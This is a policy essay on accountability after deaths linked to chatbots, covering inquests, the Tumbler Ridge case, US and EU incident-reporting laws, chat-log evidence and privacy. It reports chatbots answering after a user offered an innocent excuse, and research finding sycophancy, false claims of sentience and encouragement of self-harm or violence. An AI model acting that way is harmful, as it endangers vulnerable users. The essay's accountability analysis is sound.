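Knight's account is better evidence than most of what the public has about chatbot deaths. He had no claim against OpenAI or product to defend, and investigators had recovered and examined Luca's phone, according to Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide*, a news summary. He describes a specific failure in which the chatbot detected the danger and suggested help, but answered anyway when the user gave an innocent reason. OpenAI's lawyers say that Adam Raine also disguised his intentions. If they are right, two boys on different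 continents got past the same kind of safeguard within a month, and a shared database of case reports might have linked the two deaths long before lawyers and reporters did.

A police officer who reads a phone can find out what ChatGPT wrote, but not why it wrote it, whether the classifier flagged the exchange, whether anyone at OpenAI reviewed it, or how often the same model accepted the same excuse. Only OpenAI could have told the court those things. It reportedly responded to the inquest by saying it was updating ChatGPT to better detect distress and direct users to support, much as it had said the previous August.

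The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, had read the exchange and said ChatGPT seemed to respond to such questions with "an element of worry" but that "it certainly doesn't stop the conversation". He was concerned about the effects of AI software but felt unable to act because of its growing scope. Press coverage of the hearing mentions no prevention report to OpenAI, and there is no sign that one followed.

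The law allowed the coroner to write a report. He had identified a continuing danger, and he didn't need to know how to regulate AI, because the guidance asks coroners to name a concern and leave the solution to the recipient. He could have written to OpenAI, Ofcom or a government department. But the guidance also lets a coroner consider whether anyone is realistically likely to act on a report, and Google's reply about Leo Barber nearly four months earlier was not encouraging. His decision was lawful, but if he had written to OpenAI, the company would have had to answer a specific question publicly by a deadline, and other developers could have read both the report and the reply.

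An inquest can also mention a chatbot without any suggestion that it did harm. Charlotte Leader, a 23-year-old from Bolton, had been dead for about a year when her body was found in her flat. The last activity on her phone was messages on July 30, 2024, asking ChatGPT for help, and police said she had no other contacts, according to Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death*. The pathologist could not determine why she died, and police found no clear evidence of suicidal intent. The coroner recorded an open conclusion, which means the evidence didn't support any other. A company writing about a death like hers should also be willing to leave the cause open.

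### How often recipients reply

Many recipients of prevention reports appear to ignore them. *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022* examined reports on 219 deaths and found published replies from fewer than half of the recipients. The true response rate may be higher, because some replies may have reached the coroner but not been published. Still, other studies of prevention reports have found similarly poor rates.

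A reply can also be of little use. *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services* summarises a 2023 study by Baker and colleagues, who read 210 replies to reports about mental health deaths between 2010 and 2020. According to that summary, local authorities replied to 66% of the reports they received and NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other health services, to 47%. The researchers found that some organisations gave generic replies that didn't address the coroner's concerns, some cited existing policies that would not have prevented the death, and others blamed someone else. OpenAI's and Google's statements after a death resemble at least the first two kinds of reply.

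Once coroners have sent a prevention report, they have no power to chase a missing reply or ask for more detail in a vague one. If no reply comes, they can tell the family that the recipient has broken the law, though under the guidance they should avoid sounding irritated. They can also forward a poor reply to a regulator or national body that might be interested. Researchers at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine built the Preventable Deaths Tracker, a searchable public database, partly because nobody was adequately monitoring the replies or the promised action.

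It is even harder to find out whether the reports save lives. Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?*, note that there is little evidence on the question. Molly Rose Foundation's *Missed chances, lost lives* (2025) lists 40 prevention reports that raised concerns about suicide forums, a particular substance, or both. Coroners would probably not have needed to write so many if the first few had solved the problem. But the charity is campaigning for tighter regulation, and the number can't show how many deaths the earlier reports prevented.

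Publication has one benefit that doesn't depend on the recipient, which is that a researcher can compare 210 replies and see that organisations keep citing policies that wouldn't have helped. Nobody can do this with a confidential exchange between a regulator and a company. The regulations require recipients to state an action with a date or explain why they will take none. A developer's public account should meet the same requirement, which OpenAI's "soon" would not.

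### The Tumbler Ridge inquest

An inquest that has not yet taken place may be the most important one for AI developers. On February 10, 2026, an attacker killed eight people, six of them children, at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. On March 3 the province's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered an inquest into all nine deaths. A jury of five to seven people will hear the evidence and can make recommendations, which coroners in England and Wales may not do. The BC Coroners Service will announce the timing once the investigation is over, according to its *Chief coroner's statement on Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

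OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company has acknowledged that it considered telling the police about the conversations and decided against it, according to CP24's *B.C. pursuing legal action against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (2026). UTS reports that the attacker later opened a second account. In April, Sam Altman apologised in a letter to the community for the decision not to tell the police. In July, the province said it was pursuing legal action against the company.

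OpenAI has told the public more about its own decisions in this case than in the cases of Adam Raine or Sophie Rottenberg. It has said that it acted on the account, considered calling the police and decided not to. A conversation log would contain none of that. An inquest could also examine who made the decision, what threshold they applied, and how a banned user was able to come back. The answers would help any company that has to decide when to report a user, and would also test OpenAI's August 2025 statement that a small team reviews threats to other people and may refer imminent ones to the police.

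Baidwan may not be able to get those answers. CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that the inquest will look at AI platforms as well as the police and mental health services, but that he cannot compel OpenAI to take part. The company could still send a witness voluntarily.

Coroners in the Australian state of Victoria can also make recommendations to any minister, public statutory authority or entity to help prevent similar deaths. According to the Coroners Court of Victoria, an authority or entity that receives a recommendation must reply in writing within three months and state what action, if any, it has taken or will take. The court publishes the responses. No Australian inquest appears to have examined a chatbot's role in a death yet.

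## What the law requires AI developers to report

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring AI developers to report certain incidents to the state. Other laws, including ones in California and Oregon, require chatbot companies to disclose each year how often they referred users to a crisis line. None of these laws clearly requires a company to report that a user has died by suicide. A coroner usually hears about a chatbot from the family or the police.

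In an invented case, a 34-year-old man loses his job and, in February 2027, starts talking to a general-purpose chatbot every evening. Over six weeks he tells it several times that he wants to die. It gives him a crisis line number nine times, but on the last night it helps him write a goodbye letter. He dies on March 20. His sister finds the conversation and emails the company on March 29. The company earns more than $500 million a year, and its model is large enough to fall under all three states' incident laws.

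### Laws written for catastrophes

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, gives four kinds of incident:

- somebody gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), alters them or steals them, and a person is hurt or dies
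- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and a person is hurt or dies
- the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

In the invented case, nobody stole the weights and the model didn't deceive its developer. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A faulty update that contributed to 60 suicides in a week might not qualify either, because California treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime from murder and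 the act doesn't list it.

That leaves loss of control, for which one death is enough. SB 53 doesn't define the phrase. The sister could argue that the developer had trained the model not to help with suicide and that it helped anyway. But the legislature's findings list loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks as a source of catastrophe, and this company could have switched its chatbot off. The loss of control must also have caused the death, which the company would dispute. A company's lawyers would probably conclude that it had nothing to report, and they would probably be right.

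If the company did report, it would have 15 days from discovering the incident, which means until April 13 if the sister's email counts as the discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. On the state's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The form has no field for the model version or for what the safeguards did. The sister could use the same reporting system, but the office only has to review developers' reports.

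The public can't request the reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents. This could be informative if there were 40 incidents in a year, but if there were only one, the office might be able to safely include very little.

Illinois is the third state to use this template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois and New York both copied California's definition of an incident almost word for word, so the man's death falls outside their laws for the same reasons. The laws differ mainly in how quickly developers must report. New York allows 72 hours and California 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).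 Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A large developer that fails to file can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

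Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer has 72 hours to tell both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Illinois and New York both exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests. New York's first yearly summary is due in January 2028, and Illinois's is due by January 2029. Illinois also requires yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028, and a redacted version of each audit must go online. But the auditor checks whether the company follows its plan for catastrophic risks, and that plan might not mention suicide.

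New York's act preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. This is weaker than the no-admission clause for medicines because it doesn't prevent a report from being treated as an admission.

The three acts also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that misled the public about this man's death would not break that rule, though it might break ordinary consumer law.

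Legislators wrote the law this way deliberately. Amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators were worried about biological weapons and runaway systems. It makes sense to send warnings about either to an emergency office, but it would be odd to send it a log about a man who had lost his job.

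### Laws that count referrals

California's SB 243 is much closer to the subject. It covers "companion chatbots". California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines these by what they can do. They give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity are exempt. The invented chatbot seems to fit, since the man came back to it every evening for company. But a California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasted general-use products such as ChatGPT and Gemini with apps sold as companions, and a company could cite this to argue that the law doesn't cover its chatbot.

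If the law does apply, from July 2027 the company must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data online. The report gives the number of times the chatbot referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and describes the company's procedures for responding to suicidal users and for stopping the chatbot from encouraging them. It may include "only" this information, so the company has no duty to report the man's death and couldn't include it in this report. The total it reports in 2028 would include his nine referrals from 2027.

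That total is hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 suicidal users in a year. One company's chatbot recognises 900 of them and the other's recognises 300, and both refer each user they recognise once. The company with the worse chatbot reports the lower number, which readers could easily take to mean that its users are in less distress. The total is also the same whether 100 people each got one referral or one person got 100, as OpenAI's lawyers say Adam Raine did.

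An earlier version of the bill would have been more useful. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up suicide with a user, and to have regular audits by an independent third party. The final law leaves out the count of how often the chatbot brought up suicide, which was the only one that measured dangerous behaviour by the product.

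Legislators elsewhere copied much of SB 243. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, counts 16 states that passed chatbot laws from January through July 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that every companion chatbot law it reviewed requires companies to make reasonable efforts to refer suicidal users to help. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend this requirement to users who talk of harming others. The referral requirement doesn't itself make companies report anything. JCOTS lists yearly reports on safety metrics and adverse incidents among the usual provisions of these bills, but the reports can contain very little.

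Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), for example, requires companies to post a report on a public website by December 31 each year. The report gives the number of referrals in the previous calendar year and details of the company's procedures. The count for 2027 might therefore not appear until the end of 2028, 21 months after the man's death. A marked-up version from the Oregon Legislature shows that an earlier draft would have had companies send the reports to the Oregon Health Authority. Posting the reports publicly lets anyone read them, but no agency has a specific duty to do so. Washington also has companies post this information instead of sending it to a state agency, according to *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, a note by the law firm Miller Nash.

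Other states should copy Oregon's requirement that companies publish what their chatbot does when somebody keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after it has referred them to a crisis line. If this had applied to the invented chatbot, the sister could have compared the published procedure with what happened after each of the nine referrals. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) describes Oregon's definition of a companion as narrower than California's or Washington's. Among other things, the product must ask unprompted questions about emotional topics, which a general-purpose chatbot might not do.

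### The European Union's lower threshold

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, a single death is enough to make an incident "serious" if an incident or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. The developer must report the death to the national authority within ten days of becoming aware of the incident. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 interprets "indirectly" broadly. For example, it includes an AI system that misreads a medical scan and so leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Helping a suicidal man write a goodbye letter could plausibly count as indirectly leading to his death.

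But Article 73 covers only "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use, for example in hiring, border control or medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally high-risk, so it would fall outside Article 73 even after the article takes effect. Article 73 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers then moved to postpone the high-risk rules it depends on to December 2, 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

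Another part of the Act, Article 55, might apply. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Google have signed, sets a limit of ten days for a death. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a report on one person's suicide. But the requirement depends on a link between the model and the death, so a company that denied its chatbot was the cause, as OpenAI did in the Raine case, could decide that it had nothing to report. Neither article requires anyone to publish the report.

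The table applies each law to the invented death, assuming that it happened where the law applies.

| Law | What the company must report | Does this death count? | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | Probably not | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |
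| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | Probably not | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Yearly anonymised summary by 2029 |
| California SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals; procedures | No | Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly from July 2027 | The data, online |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Number of crisis referrals; procedures | No | Nobody; the company posts it | December 31 each year | The whole report |
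| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | Probably not | National authority | 10 days for a death | No required publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most powerful models | Possibly | AI Office | 10 days for a death, under the code | No required publication |

### What investigators can compel

Government investigators can demand much more than these laws require companies to report, including internal documents and testimony. In June 2026, OpenAI received a subpoena from several states investigating the safety of ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). The company said it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and would respond "constructively".

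The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had opened an inquiry the previous September. According to JCOTS, it sent orders to companies including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Snap and Character.AI, asking what they had done to evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions, limit the harm to children and teenagers, and tell users and parents about the risks.

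Investigators who asked for a company's records of safety incidents could obtain the details that a public account of the hypothetical death should contain, such as the classifier's scores and any emails about them. The records could also show whether the company already knew that its chatbot sometimes helped with goodbye letters. But the FTC generally keeps the documents it demands confidential, and an investigation can end without the public learning what was in them.

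The public usually learns more when a government sues. According to JCOTS, Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, claiming that the company promoted ChatGPT in a way that led ordinary consumers to believe it had clinical expertise. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board had sued Character.AI over a chatbot called "Emilie" that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". Officials can win cases like these by showing that a company misled people or that its chatbot posed as a doctor, without having to work out why a safeguard failed on a particular night. Attorneys general also already have too few staff for their other consumer cases.

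Once a developer has collected its records on a death for an investigator, it can't easily justify saying little to the public on the grounds that it needs more time to find them.

### The case for a government reporting system

Bommasani and colleagues argued for regular reporting in a June 2025 report that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had requested. They reason that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, so governments need to know what happens once people are using a product. Agencies that already have authority over a type of harm could often act on the reports without new powers over AI. Where no agency has the authority, legislators would learn of the gap from the reports. In the invented case, a report about the goodbye letter might go to a health department, which might find that it can't require any change to a chatbot.

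Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. Its findings cite the report and repeat its argument that incident reporting lets governments monitor the effects of AI after release, but the legislature applied this argument almost entirely to catastrophes. It also based its threshold on computing power, although Bommasani and colleagues had advised matching thresholds to the policy's purpose and had mentioned the number of users as an alternative. Computing power is a reasonable measure for the risk of biological weapons, because larger models tend to be more capable, but the number of users matters more for suicides. Character.AI probably never trained a model above California's threshold, yet Sewell Setzer spent months talking to one of its characters.

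Some legislators have proposed broader reporting. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a separate bill from SB 315, covered large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers, and required the Attorney General to set up a way for companies and the public to report safety incidents. JCOTS suggests that Virginia require companies to report adverse incidents, including inappropriate responses to users in crisis, to its health agencies. It also suggests collecting data from local mental health services on crises associated with digital harms. That data would help cover deaths that developers never hear about, much as hospitals' reports do for medical devices. The commission draws on experience with social media, where it found that companies' voluntary commitments had mostly failed and a lack of public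 data had delayed action.

One objection is the cost. If an agency received a report on each of the 14,000 or so suicides expected every year among 100 million users, and spent four hours on each report, it would need 56,000 hours a year, or about 28 full-time staff. The real number of reports would be far smaller, because a company rarely learns that a user has died. New York already charges large developers for the cost of running its law, so taxpayers wouldn't have to pay for this either. Hiring qualified staff may be harder than funding them. According to JCOTS, Virginia has no oversight agency with the technical expertise to carry out an AI law.

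Over-reporting is a more serious problem. If companies had to report every poor reply to a user in crisis, the few that preceded a death could get lost among them. New York's short deadline and million-dollar penalty would encourage over-reporting if the state applied them to a vague definition, since a cautious lawyer would file a report when in doubt. The four-fact test for medicines would prevent most of these unnecessary reports. The man's death would meet the test because of his sister's email, but a suicide by someone who had used the chatbot only for recipes would not, unless somebody had a reason to suspect a link.

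The strongest objection to publishing incident reports is confidentiality. Companies may describe their failures more frankly if only a regulator will read the report, and a family may not want strangers to read about a relative's last night. These are good reasons to withhold parts of a report, but California, New York and Illinois exempt all of it from public disclosure, even harmless details such as the model's name. The same laws have a better rule for the safety plans developers must publish. A developer may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger the public, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of material it removed and why. States could apply this rule to incident reports and add an exemption for private details about the person who died.

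The exemptions restrict what the public can demand from a state agency, but nothing in the three acts stops a developer from publishing its own report, including one on a death it had no duty to report.

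## Conversation logs, privacy and the risk of imitation

A developer that publishes its own report on a user's death must decide how much of the conversation log to include. The log shows the order of events, which no autopsy or relative's memory can supply. For example, it can show that a chatbot refused a request, then granted it ten minutes later after the user reworded it. But the log is also one of the most private documents a person can leave behind, and parts of it may be dangerous to other readers.

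### What researchers learned from 19 logs

Moore and colleagues, who drew up the list of 28 kinds of message, carried out the first in-depth study of logs from people harmed by chatbots. They studied delusional spirals, in which a user's false beliefs grow over long conversations, often with the chatbot's encouragement. OpenAI helped fund the project, but the chats came from users and their relatives. Some people uploaded them through an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Others shared them through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, which had identifying details removed before passing them on.

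The researchers excluded eight logs because they weren't in English, so they would have excluded a log like Bowen Wan's. They also excluded logs that were hard to process or showed no sign of delusion. The remaining logs came from 19 people and contained 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, and one had 5,067. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

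A language model scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each of the 28 descriptions, using the three messages before it as context. A score of 7 usually counted as a match, but messages about harm needed a 9. Two researchers then read every message the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and kept 69 of the 81 suicidal ones and 82 of the 133 violent ones. The count excludes any messages the model missed.

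More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed sycophancy, such as flattery or telling users that their ideas would change history, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. In the 69 cases where users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm 9.9% of the time, or in about seven cases. They discouraged violent thoughts only 16.7% of the time. How often they encouraged violence is unclear, because the paper gives both 17% and 33.3%.

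Other findings depend on the order of the messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romance may keep people chatting, or people who would have long conversations anyway may be more likely to express romantic interest. Either way, a developer can test whether its own chatbot responds in kind when a user declares love.

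The study can't show how common these spirals are or what causes them. All the cases came from people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them, and there was no comparison group of people who had chatted just as long without trouble. Two of the 19 participants supplied nearly half of the messages. The model also flagged too many matches. It found 49 in a random sample of 280 messages, but the majority of human readers agreed with only 19 of those matches. The researchers therefore recommend the tool only for broad statistics or for choosing which messages people should read.

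The researchers also couldn't identify the model that nine of the 19 had used, a problem any developer could solve. ChatGPT's own export file records the model and the time of each message, but a PDF or a Word document may not. The export file also includes hidden messages that can influence a reply without appearing on the screen. If a user edits a message or asks for another reply, the file keeps both versions as separate branches. Character.AI's claim that Sewell Setzer had rewritten some of the character's replies was about this kind of record. A company that says it has read the full log should say whether it read every branch.

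### The counts in the Raine case

Lawyers can also compile statistics from a log. In Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), the family's lawyers count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

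The comparison between Adam's 213 mentions of suicide and the chatbot's 1,275 is weaker evidence than it looks. A chatbot's replies are often much longer than the user's messages, and a reply that recommends a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The lawyers' count of 1,275 may therefore include many of the 100-odd referrals to help that OpenAI cites in its defence. But even if each referral answered a different mention by Adam, about half of his mentions would have received no referral.

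The weekly figures are more useful because they have dates. They suggest that the danger was growing and that software could detect the growth. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the family's lawyers, calls this a tenfold increase in its *Litigation Case Study*. That is right if the count started at two flags a week, but if it started at three, the increase was about sevenfold.

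The number of flagged messages depends heavily on the confidence threshold a company chooses. If OpenAI had sent every message above 90% to a human reviewer, the reviewer would have received 23 from Adam's account. With a threshold of 50%, the reviewer would have received 181. But no threshold would have caught the last image he uploaded, which according to the complaint scored 0% for self-harm risk although it should have caused alarm. A count of flagged messages would leave out this image and anything else the classifier missed.

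It is also unclear whether OpenAI recorded the scores in real time, as the lawyers say. The scores are attributed to its Moderation API, a classifier that OpenAI also offers to outside programmers, so the lawyers may have run the messages through it after Adam's death. If so, the scores show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but the classifier inside ChatGPT may have scored the messages differently at the time. OpenAI could settle this by publishing its own scores, which would reveal nothing about Adam that isn't already in the lawsuit.

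### The dispute over excerpts

The family also quoted many of the chats in their complaint. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reprinted some of them the same day. OpenAI called the family's excerpts selective and based its defence on a full reading of the log. But it filed the transcripts under seal, so nobody outside the case could check that reading.

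The company had sealed the log, citing its sensitivity, but the parents then chose to keep only part of it sealed.

OpenAI's objection to excerpts is generally reasonable. One terrible reply might follow fifty good ones, and a reader who sees only that reply will misjudge the product. But OpenAI's count of referrals is also selective. A timeline of both the referrals and the dangerous replies would give the context OpenAI wanted without requiring anyone to publish the transcripts.

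In December 2026, a federal judge in California rejected a similar attempt at secrecy. Victims of the Tumbler Ridge attack, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI and Sam Altman. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (Owen, 2026) reports that both had fought to keep the attacker's chat logs secret. According to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026), Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found no specific, compelling reason to seal all of the logs, partly because the press had already reported many of them. She set their release for December 8.

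Corley allowed the court to withhold tactical or operational advice about weapons and explosives, along with some identifying information, as the plaintiffs had requested. She also rejected OpenAI's argument based on the Stored Communications Act, the law Google cited when a British coroner wanted Leo Barber's data. Her ruling won't help the coroner much because it concerns records in an American lawsuit, but it shows that a court can remove dangerous instructions from a log without withholding the whole log.

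### Who can obtain a dead user's log

The Raines could read their son's chats because they had his devices, but other families depend on the company for access. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that OpenAI refused to provide his full chat logs, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). TechBriefly's *Estate sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother* (2025) adds that, according to the complaint, the company cited a separate confidentiality agreement. Both reports give only the estate's side of the refusal.

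OpenAI has some reason for caution, since the account belonged to the killer and the request came from the victim's estate. But Soelberg's estate has also sued. Courthouse News reports that its administrator, Emily Lyons, filed a federal case in December 2025. OpenAI argued that the case was too similar to the one in state court, but the judge let it go ahead on April 13, 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Lyons acts for the account holder, so refusing to show her the log would be harder to defend on grounds of his privacy.

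Most American states have adopted a model law, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, under which an executor generally gets the content of a dead person's messages only if that person had agreed to it, for example in a will. This is less access than many families expect. The drafters had email and social media in mind. A chatbot user has no human correspondent whose privacy the law needs to protect, and it isn't settled how the rules apply.

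A dead user's log may also pass to a new owner if the developer sells its service. Character.AI announced bankruptcy in October 2026, and 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform. The sale still needed court approval and would include user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

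That exception prevents a stranger from buying children's conversations. But several of the deaths linked to Character.AI were of children, and someone has to keep those logs safe while families and researchers still have questions. Any promise to preserve a log after a death should therefore bind any future owner of the company.

### Whose privacy is at stake

The dead person's privacy comes first, although the law protects it rather weakly. The EU's general data protection rules don't apply to the dead, and in most American states a claim for invasion of privacy ends when the person dies. American medical privacy rules protect a patient's records for 50 years after death, but they bind doctors and insurers and generally don't cover what somebody types into ChatGPT. A developer may therefore be legally free to publish things the user would have hated anyone to read. Sophie Rottenberg had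 confided only in ChatGPT, so her family learned what she had chosen to hide just by reading the log.

Relatives may need the log to understand the death but want nobody else to see it. The US Supreme Court recognised relatives' interest in privacy in *National Archives v. Favish* (2004), when it let the government withhold photographs of a dead official to protect his family. Relatives can also disagree with each other. For example, a mother may want to publish the whole log, while a brother whom the user complained about for months may not want any of it published.

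The other people mentioned in a chat log never agreed to its publication. According to Axios, Soelberg's chats portrayed people he mentioned, including shop workers and Uber Eats drivers, as enemies. Publishing the full text could expose a driver by name as part of a murderer's delusions, and neither the company nor the family can consent for him. Publishing only the chatbot's half wouldn't protect him much, because its replies repeat what the user told it.

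Other users have an interest in what happens to their conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that, in the newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million anonymised chat logs despite its privacy objections. Another judge upheld the order, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*. He reasoned that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and that three protections were enough: a sample much smaller than the billions of logs available, the removal of identifying details, and a limit on who could see the data. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the court ordered 88 million more output logs in March 2026.

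Users may not accept this reasoning. Two users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, claiming that outside companies' staff had reviewed millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If people expect a company to publish their chats when they die, some will stop confiding in chatbots. A few might turn to a friend or a doctor instead, but others may have nobody else to tell. A developer can reduce this fear by announcing in advance what it will and will never publish after a death.

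### Why removing the name doesn't work

De-identification means removing or replacing details that point to a particular person. Moore and colleagues used software to replace names, email addresses and phone numbers in the logs with fake ones. They still decided not to release the logs in full. Some participants had appeared in prominent news stories, and a reader who remembers those stories might recognise one of them from the paper's short summaries.

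Anonymization relies on one person's record resembling many others. About 49,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year, so "a man in his fifties who died in the first half of the year" could be any of more than a thousand people. But if one such man's family sues, newspapers might report that he was a retired teacher who had used a certain chatbot for five months. If the company then publishes an anonymous account of a former teacher in his fifties who used the chatbot for five months, any reader can match the two and learn everything in the account that the newspapers didn't report.

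Vaguer wording won't always conceal the man's identity. If the company publishes its account the day after the lawsuit, the date alone may identify him. A single quoted sentence will also identify him if it appears in the complaint, because anyone can search for it.

After a publicised death, the developer should assume that readers know who the person was, even if it doesn't print the name. It should then disclose a detail only if the public already knows it or other people need it to prevent a death. Under this test, the developer could easily justify disclosing the model version, but not the user's opinion of his brother.

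### Imitation

Suicides can rise after heavy coverage of a suicide, an effect that researchers call contagion. The best summary of the evidence is *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2020), which pooled studies that compared suicide rates before and after news coverage. In the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, deaths by suicide rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%). In the United States, where roughly 4,000 people die by suicide each month, a 13% rise for a month would mean about 520 more deaths.

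These studies followed whole populations, so they can't show that any particular person had read the news. Something else might have raised the rate in the same weeks, but it is unlikely to have also favoured the method in the headlines, which makes the 30% figure more convincing. There is also some evidence that restrained reporting helps. Austrian journalists received guidelines in 1987 after a run of deaths at one kind of public place in Vienna, and deaths and attempts there fell by about 80% within six months. This was one city with no comparison group, so it is limited evidence by itself.

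The same review found no clear effect from general reporting on suicide. This matters because a company could otherwise use contagion as an excuse to say nothing. The evidence supports leaving out methods and not glamorizing the death, but not hiding the fact that somebody died or that a safeguard failed. No study has tested the effect of a company's public account, which would normally reach far fewer people than news of a celebrity's death unless the press picked it up.

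The World Health Organization's guidance for journalists, *Preventing suicide: a resource for media professionals* (2023), advises them to leave out:

- the method, and the place where the person died
- suicide notes and a person's final messages
- photographs, recordings and links to social media
- language that romanticises suicide or presents it as a solution
- a single, simple explanation for the death

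It also asks them to tell readers where to get help. Hendrix does this by ending his article with 988, the number Americans can call or text in a crisis.

An unedited log could go against nearly all of this advice. It may contain final messages and questions about methods, and Samaritans warned in a February 2026 briefing that chatbots can expose users to information about methods. The chatbot's replies may be the most dangerous part, because a person's own last messages are often short and confused, while a chatbot can produce fluent, sympathetic paragraphs that make death sound reasonable. A lonely reader may find them as persuasive as the user did. A developer can't withdraw the passages of this kind that families and lawyers have published in lawsuits, but it doesn't have to republish them.

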